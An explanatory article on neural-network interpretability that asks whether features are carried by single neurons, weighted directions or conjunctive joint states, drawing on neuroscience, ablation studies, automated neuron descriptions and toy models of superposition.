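# How researchers decide whether a neural network's features lie in single neurons or in joint states

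## Neurons, directions and joint states

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, called neurons. A training procedure adjusts the connections between them until the network does its task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Training does not produce a description of how the network works, and interpretability is the field that tries to supply one. An old question in the field is whether a property of the input, such as a face in a picture or a plural noun in a sentence, is represented by one neuron or by several together. Researchers who look in the wrong place can miss the property, or disturb several others when they try to remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that has moved away from the single neuron as its unit of study because so many neurons respond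 to several unrelated things. It leaves open what form the replacement should take.

### Neurons, layers and activation vectors

A neuron, or unit, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the list of their activations on one input is the layer's activation vector. A layer of 1,000 neurons gives 1,000 numbers per input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 1,000-dimensional space. After training, the weights stay fixed as the activations change from input to input.

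Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector h at each token's position, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer updates it twice:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part, Attn, consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position by itself. Since every part adds its output to what was there before, the residual stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything the earlier parts have added. Inside the MLP there are two steps:

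m = σ(W₁h′ + b₁)

MLP(h′) = W₂m + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each coordinate separately. The vector m holds the MLP activations. The MLP output, W₂m + b₂, mixes those activations into a vector of the same length as the residual stream.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call any coordinate of any of these vectors a neuron. A stricter usage reserves the word for coordinates that each have their own nonlinear function, such as those of m. This is justified because no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, as Barez and colleagues explain, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have the same network. Rotating the MLP activations, however, would change what σ does to them. Whether a single neuron carries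 a feature therefore has a definite answer for the MLP activations, but for the residual stream the answer depends on a choice of coordinates that the network's computation does not fix.

### Three codes for one feature

Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and four equally common kinds of input, and we want to know how it represents the yes-or-no feature "this noun is plural". In a dedicated code, A equals the answer and B represents something else.

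| A | B | Plural? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes |

In a weighted-sum code, both neurons contribute and neither settles the matter.

| A | B | A + B | Plural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |

Someone who sees only A knows the answer when A is 0 or 2 but must guess when A is 1, so they are right three times in four on average. The sum A + B gives the right answer every time. The difference A − B can carry a second feature, such as whether the noun names a living thing. A weighted sum like these, with the same weights for every input, is a direction in activation space.

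The exclusive-or code marks a plural by having exactly one of the two neurons on.

| A | B | Plural? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Now A is on for half of the plurals and half of the singulars, and so is B, so the state of either neuron alone doesn't help distinguish plural from singular. No weighted sum of the two gets every row right either. Suppose the rule were "plural whenever aA + bB exceeds a threshold t". The first row is singular, so t is at least 0. The two plural rows require a and b each to exceed t, and since t is not negative, a + b must exceed t as well. But the last row is singular, which requires a + b to be no greater than t, a contradiction. Reading the code therefore takes a nonlinear step, such as adding a neuron C that comes on only when A and B are both on. A + B − 2C then equals 1 in the plural rows and 0 in the singular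 rows.

A joint state is the values of two or more neurons taken together, and the simplest way to read one is with a direction. The exclusive-or code is a conjunction, which is a joint state whose information can't be assembled from its neurons taken separately.

Researchers call both the weighted-sum code and the exclusive-or code "distributed", but the two need different tests. A search for the best weighted sum will fully recover the first but can't fully recover the second. Testing groups of neurons directly takes a lot of computation, since n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, more than a trillion for only 40 neurons. Real networks are also noisier than these tables, and their codes can be partly additive and partly conjunctive.

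### From Barlow's neurons to mixed selectivity

Researchers first asked this question about brains. Barlow (1972), in *Single Units and Sensation*, proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible, and each active neuron stands for an event about as complex as those that words name. Others had already suggested that the brain might use a dedicated code, recognising objects with highly selective cells, such as cells for faces.

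Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared two ways for an artificial network to represent entities. A local representation has one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They granted that local representations are easier to understand and build, but argued for distributed ones partly because they help a network generalise. When a network with distributed representations learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections leading out of the active units. If the pattern for gorillas is similar, the same change makes the network predict that gorillas like onions too. A local scheme needs an extra process to get this result. They also thought the two schemes hard to distinguish, since a local unit that spreads its activity to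 related units leaves many units active at once.

Their definition covers quite different codes. In the ape example, each unit has its own meaning, at a finer grain than a whole animal. They called these finer meanings "microfeatures". An exclusive-or code also fits the definition, though none of its units alone carries information about the feature. Paul Smolensky discussed the relation between units and concepts in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing), a chapter of the same two-volume work, which Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) edited. Smolensky's *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) described concepts as patterns over many units, with each unit standing for something finer than a concept. Smolensky later treated the single neuron as having no conceptual meaning by itself, since it helps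 to encode several symbols at once.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) reported evidence for joint codes in the brain in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and following rules, and found single neurons that responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task. When they removed individual cells' selectivity for one aspect from the data, they could still decode that aspect from the population.

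This mixing can be additive or nonlinear. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines a neuron as having nonlinear mixed selectivity when its response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. Neuron C above is an example. Such neurons are useful because they let a weighted sum read what was a conjunction, in this case of A and B. Adding a few neurons to a set can therefore turn a joint code into a simple one, so the number of neurons a feature takes depends on which neurons one counts. It is less certain how much nonlinear mixing the cortex contains. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only a limited amount in either area.

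### What counts as a feature

So far, "feature" has meant a property of the input that a network represents and may use. "Plural noun" is a feature in this sense, however the network represents it. Many papers use the word more narrowly.

In early work on image networks, researchers looked for single units that matched a nameable concept and treated each such unit as a feature. Other researchers define a feature as a direction in activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ. The projection of the activation vector onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting φ changes the network's behaviour accordingly. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that counts any subspace, the set of vectors spanned by one or more directions, as a feature. They treat whether a given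 subspace means anything as a separate empirical question.

People who work with sparse autoencoders use "feature" to mean an entry in a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and every direction on the list counts as a feature, even if nobody has been able to describe it. For Mueller and colleagues, the basic unit of explanation is a node in a causal graph, a simplified diagram of the steps from input to output. A node can stand for a neuron, a group of neurons, an attention head or a direction, and it is included because of its effect on what the network does. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects it.

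Applied to the two-neuron codes, these definitions put "plural" in different places.

| Meaning of "feature" | Dedicated code | Weighted-sum code | Exclusive-or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | neuron A | nowhere | nowhere |
| Direction | the axis of A | A + B | nowhere |
| Subspace | the axis of A | the line along A + B | the whole plane of A and B |
| Dictionary entry | one entry | one entry | no single entry |
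| Node in a causal graph | neuron A | the direction A + B | the pair A and B |

A standard sparse autoencoder switches an entry on when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold, so by the argument above no entry can come on for the two plural rows in the exclusive-or column and stay off for the other two. Saying that the plural feature lies in the whole plane is correct but nearly useless, because the plane holds everything that A and B could carry. Two teams could agree on every activation in the same network and still disagree about whether it has a plural feature. Joshi and colleagues blame this ambiguity for much of the difficulty in comparing papers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend that researchers treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and test it against smaller and larger units. Someone who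 finds a selective neuron should ask whether the wider population carries the same information, and someone who finds a population code should ask whether a few neurons would be enough.

### Correlation, readout and use

Even with a fixed definition of a feature, researchers can mean different things when they say a network "has" one. They may mean that some of the network's activity rises and falls with the feature, that an observer could recover the feature from the activity, or that the network's later steps depend on it.

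Correlation is the cheapest to measure. In the exclusive-or code it is zero for both neurons, although together they determine the answer.

To test for readout, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that receives activation vectors and predicts the feature. The result depends on what the probe can compute. On the exclusive-or code, a linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right, while a probe that adds a neuron like C to A and B can get all four. Mueller and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed by detecting some other property that happens to accompany the intended one. Even when a probe does read the intended feature, its success does not show that the network reads it too. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise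 what they see. They cite similar results for language models, which encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require.

Showing that a network uses a feature requires an intervention. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a language model declines harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This still doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new attempts to trick the model. They say it takes stronger evidence still to establish what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with.

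The most common intervention is ablation. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the output with a normal run's. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation, or noise. Mueller and colleagues warn that this choice strongly affects which components appear important. If the replacement comes from the network's run on another chosen input, the experiment is an interchange intervention, the basic operation of causal abstraction.

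Ablation and correlation can disagree even with two neurons. Suppose later layers correctly read the dedicated code from A, the weighted-sum code from whether A + B is at least 2, and the exclusive-or code from A + B − 2C. The table compares what an observer can guess from one neuron with how well the network performs after an experimenter sets that neuron to zero.

| Code | Guess from A alone | Guess from B alone | Network with A at zero | Network with B at zero |
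|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Weighted sum | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Exclusive-or | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ablating A does the same damage in the dedicated code as in the exclusive-or code, so a researcher who tried only that experiment might conclude that both codes have a "plural neuron". A researcher who looked only at correlations would dismiss A as irrelevant in the exclusive-or code, because guessing from A alone is right 50% of the time, which is chance. Guessing from B in the dedicated code is also right 50% of the time, but there B has nothing to do with plurals. Ablation distinguishes these two cases, because setting A to zero ruins the exclusive-or code while setting B to zero leaves the dedicated code intact.

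An ablation effect also does not establish what the component does. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finches whose song breaks down when experimenters suddenly silence a brain region, yet recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream too, so the effect is weaker evidence of what the region itself does than it first appears. Conversely, ablation can make a component look less important than it was. When researchers ablate an attention head in a neural network, later components sometimes compensate for part of its missing contribution.

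A circuit is a subset of a network's components, along with the connections between them, that together perform a task. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour over a whole collection of prompts. One such circuit consists of attention heads that pick out the indirect object of a sentence, the person to whom something is given. Other researchers trace how features lead to the output on a single prompt. In both approaches, the circuit is made up of whatever units the researchers chose. A graph whose nodes are whole attention heads can show that a head matters, but each head outputs a long vector, and the graph cannot show whether the relevant feature lies in one coordinate of that vector or in a combination of many.

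## Testing one neuron at a time

The simplest hypothesis to test is that a feature lies in a single neuron. Researchers look at which inputs activate the neuron, compare it with arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and switch it off to see what the network can no longer do. Most early work used image networks, where it is fairly easy to see what a neuron responds to. Later work studied language models and included attempts to have one model describe another's neurons.

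### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Researchers usually start by running many inputs through a network, collecting the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and looking for something they share. If the top ten images all show lamps, the neuron might be a lamp detector. But this method depends on what the viewer notices, and it leaves out every image outside the top ten. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the viewer's judgment with a fixed list of concepts and a score.

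The researchers studied convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. Each unit in such a network applies the same small set of weights at each position across the image, producing a grid of activations called its activation map. To compare these maps with concepts, the researchers merged several existing image collections into Broden, a dataset with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

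To score unit k, they first find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of places across all the images. They then enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold. If M_k(x) is the marked region in image x, and L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

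The bars denote the number of pixels in a region, and the sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as c. The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify for the same unit, they keep the highest-scoring one.

This cutoff is lenient. Two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each lies inside the other. It is still well above chance, since a unit that marked 0.5% of pixels at random would score no more than about 0.005 on any concept. Because a unit marks only 0.5% of pixels, a concept that fills 10% of them can score at most about 0.05, even if every pixel the unit marks is correct. So calling a unit a "lamp detector" means that its strongest responses fall on lamps much more often than chance would predict,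 though it may not respond to every lamp.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the automatic labels fitted. They tested units of AlexNet, an early image network, and included only those for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures those units respond to. A unit that matches a concept missing from Broden gets a low score even if its role is clear.

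### Neurons against random directions

A match between a neuron and a concept means less if almost any direction in activation space would also match some concept. Each neuron's axis is one such direction, so researchers can test this by comparing neurons with randomly weighted sums of neurons.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the comparison by eye. For neuron i they looked for the images x with the largest value of

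⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

where φ(x) is the activation vector and e_i has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so the product is just the neuron's activation. They then replaced e_i with a random vector v. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, while the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs that most strongly activated AlexNet's neurons and its random directions also looked about equally coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that the individual neurons have no special claim to it.

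Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a rotation. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places, and multiplied the activations f(x) by a random rotation matrix Q. Each new coordinate is then a mixture of all 256 units. No information is lost, because the rest of the network, g, can undo the rotation before continuing:

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

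The rotated network gave exactly the same answers as the original, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations produced smaller drops. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the number should have stayed about the same.

Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images and accepted any property a viewer could name after seeing them. Such a property is easy to find if the network gives similar images similar activation vectors, because the images furthest along any direction will then often be neighbours. Bau and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance, used many more of each unit's responses, and checked where in the image those responses occurred. They also counted distinct concepts, so a rotated layer in which many directions matched the same concept would score poorly. Together, these differences explain how random directions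 can look meaningful and still fail a stricter test, though neither experiment separates their effects.

A later experiment on text supports this explanation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took sentences from four collections of text and ranked them by how strongly they activated a neuron, or a random direction, in the language model BERT. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each top ten and in sets of ten sentences drawn at random, without knowing which sets were random draws. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. The "neurons" here were coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector, which lack nonlinear functions of their own, so there was less reason to expect their axes to be special. The result shows that a coherent top ten proves little,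 but it doesn't overturn the finding on AlexNet.

The rotation test shows that neurons match concepts better than the average direction does, but it does not show that they match better than the best one. For example, a feature spread evenly over five of 256 neurons would have its own direction, but a random rotation would almost never produce a direction close to it.

### Removing one neuron

Neither selectivity nor rotation shows whether a network relies on a neuron. For that, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, turned to ablation. They first gave each unit a selectivity index:

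selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test data. In convolutional networks, they zeroed a unit's whole activation map. They chose zero because setting a unit to its average activation hurt performance more.

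Removing more selective units did not consistently do more damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

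Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalised poorly depended more on single units. Networks that had to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as the researchers removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the same unaltered CIFAR-10 data, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The researchers suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might be misleading. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, so the result might not apply to units selective for features such as wheels or fur.

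Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. One AlexNet unit responded mainly to beds. When it was removed, the network's accuracy across 365 kinds of place fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points but lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

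The two measures disagree because overall accuracy averages across classes. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the mean of the class drops. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points and leaves the other 364 classes unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point therefore looks about seven times as important when judged by overall accuracy.

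| Effect of removing the unit | Overall drop | Largest class drop |
|---|---|---|
| One class loses 50 points, 364 lose nothing | 0.14 points | 50 points |
| All 365 classes lose 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

A selective unit will usually resemble the first row. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit hurt overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more. They confirmed the small overall effects that Morcos and colleagues had reported, so the disagreement is about whether selective units are worth studying. Zhou and colleagues have the stronger argument, because an average over hundreds of classes will hide the effect of removing a unit that matters for only three of them.

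But the largest of 365 drops could be sizeable by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by rotating the layer, as in Network Dissection, and removing random directions instead of units. This did less damage to the worst-hit class, which is causal evidence that the neurons' axes are special in these networks. They also tested whether a unit's concept scores could predict which class its removal would hurt most. A classifier trained on units from three copies of the network predicted the right class for 39% of units in two other copies, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

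Most classes still depended on several units. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference.

How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the worst-class damage in the layer where Zhou and colleagues applied it, and left fewer interpretable units there. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had a similar but weaker effect. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation made units less selective for single classes, while each unit carried more information about the classes overall. Finding a bed neuron in one network is therefore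 weak evidence about a network trained differently. Damage from removing a neuron also does not prove that the neuron carried the feature alone, as the two-neuron codes showed, and backup components can compensate for the removal so that no damage appears.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Network Dissection requires a list of labelled concepts, which is hard to draw up for a language model because its neurons might respond to anything from a grammatical ending to a topic. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the labels instead. They applied the method to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model.

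*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the procedure. GPT-4 first receives five excerpts, each 64 tokens long, on which the neuron is strongly active, together with the activations. It writes a short description, such as "days of the week". A simulator, which is another run of a language model, then receives the description and a set of excerpts without their activations. For each token it predicts an activation from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a, pooled over all tokens t:

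r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(s_t − s̄)²]

The bars over a and s mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The test set usually mixes five strongly activating excerpts with five random ones.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of 1%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI said in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. It also said that the descriptions cover what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model to capitalise the next word or help it count sentences.

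*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still describes this as the dominant framework, but researchers have since changed most of its parts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Researchers also now describe more than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as anything that yields one number per input, including directions and sparse-autoencoder features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the explainer receives a direction among its input tokens and learns to describe what activates it, though a simulator still scores the descriptions.

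Other researchers try to fix the descriptions. To handle polysemantic neurons, *NeuronScope* (2026) splits one description into several independent conditions, any of which can activate the neuron. *ADAG* (2026) addresses the gap OpenAI acknowledged by using one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it contributes to.

Researchers now also use simulation on image networks. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) introduced a test, later used in *LINE* (2026), in which a model trained on images and text predicts from a description how strongly a neuron will respond to each picture. The 2024 paper found that descriptions from several earlier methods, including Network Dissection, did poorly on this test. A label can fit a neuron's strongest responses well and still predict little about its other responses.

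### How descriptions fail

Top examples can mislead even when their pattern is obvious. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined BERT neurons including number 221 in the last layer. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across all four collections studied, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

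Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the collections. Each occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different part of the space in each collection. Some directions did have a consistent meaning within one collection. Depending on the collection, in 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed this in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, a drop that a researcher using one collection would not have seen.

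Even within one collection, judging a description by the top examples measures only recall, the share of a neuron's activating inputs that fit the description, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Top Activations*. It doesn't measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both for 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had a language model list words that fit each description and put them into sentences. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fit the description.

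Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but they are wrong often enough that Huang and colleagues call it risky to rely on them. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The standard is strict, since any activation above zero counts as active, and a description might be right about a neuron's strong responses but miss its faint ones.

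They also explain how a bad description can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.5, but the error shows up only if a test excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, there is about a 0.5% chance that a random sample of five will include one. The other 99.5% of the time, the description can get a perfect score.

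The opposite problem is that a score can look respectable even when the description contributes nothing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons and found that GPT-4's simulator had an average correlation of 0.160. The published test files list the five strongly activating excerpts first. A rule that ignored the description and predicted 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 everywhere else averaged 0.227. GPT-4 was not shown this order, so its score did not depend on it. But the comparison shows that a method can reach scores of this size by distinguishing active passages from inactive ones, without identifying which word in a passage matters.

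Chen found a similar flaw in fuzzing, a newer test used mostly for sparse-autoencoder features, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in an excerpt fit a description. In 1,001 stored test runs, the correct and incorrect excerpts usually had different numbers of marks. A rule that was given the number of marks in the incorrect excerpts was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. When Chen equalized the number of marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance. Only one of the original scorers was still available for a rerun, and its accuracy barely changed, so it had apparently not been relying on the number of marks.

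This criticism applies more to the scores than to the descriptions. On the 400 neurons, a newer simulator averaged a score of 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the best score that a rule can get without the description.

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether a described neuron affects the model's output, which none of these measurements shows. In their simplest illustration, a model reads "The year after 2023 is" while some of its neurons are set to the values they would have if the year were 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, changing verb tense and naming capital cities. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions tied them to the relevant concept, then swapped the values of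 the top-ranked ones.

On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their descriptions worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen ones, though descriptions of numerical neurons did somewhat better. Ranking neurons by how closely their measured activations followed the concept worked far better, so the descriptions didn't fail just because MLP neurons had no effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect, but that was still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way.

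## Why one neuron often carries several features

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features, and such neurons are a likely reason so many single-neuron descriptions fail. The main explanation is superposition. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a network might do better by representing many more features than that. It can do so by letting their directions overlap, although this causes some interference between features. Each neuron then contributes to many features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to show when this helps.

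### Five features in two dimensions

Their simplest network compresses n feature values, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight table W is the direction W_i that represents feature i. To read the feature back, the network projects h onto the same direction, adds a constant b_i and applies ReLU. The data are artificial, so the researchers know exactly which features exist. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the following loss, summed over all inputs:

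L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, a network with m hidden dimensions does best by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignoring the rest. With the ReLU, it can represent more than m features. When Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU version to represent five features in two dimensions, with each feature zero 90% of the time, the five feature directions formed a pentagon.

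Suppose the pentagon is regular, all the directions have length 1 and the constants are zero. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their overlap (the product W_i · W_j) is cos 72°, or about 0.31. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are absent, the projections onto the five directions are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

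The ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, leaving the correct value for feature 1 and a faint false signal for each of its neighbours. Adding a constant of −0.31 would remove those false signals too, but it would also reduce feature 1 to 0.69. The network can make up for that by lengthening its directions. The trained networks made a mild version of this adjustment.

No other arrangement has a smaller total overlap than the pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives d(d − m)/m as the minimum sum of squared overlaps, over all ordered pairs, for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions. For five directions in two dimensions the minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches exactly. About 87% of that total comes from negative overlaps, which do no harm as long as only one feature is present.

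Several features at once are more of a problem.

| Features present, each with value 1 | Reconstructed values of features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |
| all five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are present, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. When all five are present, their directions cancel, so no decoder could distinguish this input from an empty one.

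Sparsity makes these errors rare. If each of five features is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. At 1% this falls to about 0.1% of inputs, while at 50% it rises to 81%.

### What changes as sparsity falls

When Elhage and colleagues lowered the sparsity from 90% to 80%, the pentagon disappeared. The network represented the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. When every feature was always present, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three.

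Shi and colleagues show why with a smaller case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and the network has one number to store them in. It can store h = f₁ − f₂ and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works unless both are present, when h is 0 and both are read as absent, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing f₁ perfectly and always reporting f₂ as absent has an expected error of p, so sharing the number is better whenever p is below one half.

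The better choice changes abruptly at that point. Elhage and colleagues saw similarly sharp changes in trained networks, where an extra feature could go unrepresented, share a dimension or get its own. The outcome in those networks also depended on the feature's importance.

The same example shows why a poor linear probe score doesn't mean a feature is missing. However rare the two features are, the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of either one, while the ReLU readout approaches a perfect score as p falls.

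### Why the axes matter

The pentagon can sit at any angle. Like the residual stream, h has no axes that the network's computation singles out, so rotating all the directions with a matrix O leaves the outputs unchanged:

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW

At one angle, feature 1 lies exactly on the first axis. At most angles, no feature lies on either.

Applying a ReLU to each hidden coordinate, h = ReLU(Wx), fixes the axes, as σ does for the MLP activations. Axes the architecture fixes this way form a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network with ten features and five neurons, and the features lined up with neurons, though not always one to one.

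| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons carry |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | one feature each |
| about 20% to 50% | three neurons carry one feature each, and the other two share three features |
| about 5% to 8% | eight features, with every neuron polysemantic |
| 4% or less | ten features, each on a pair of neurons |

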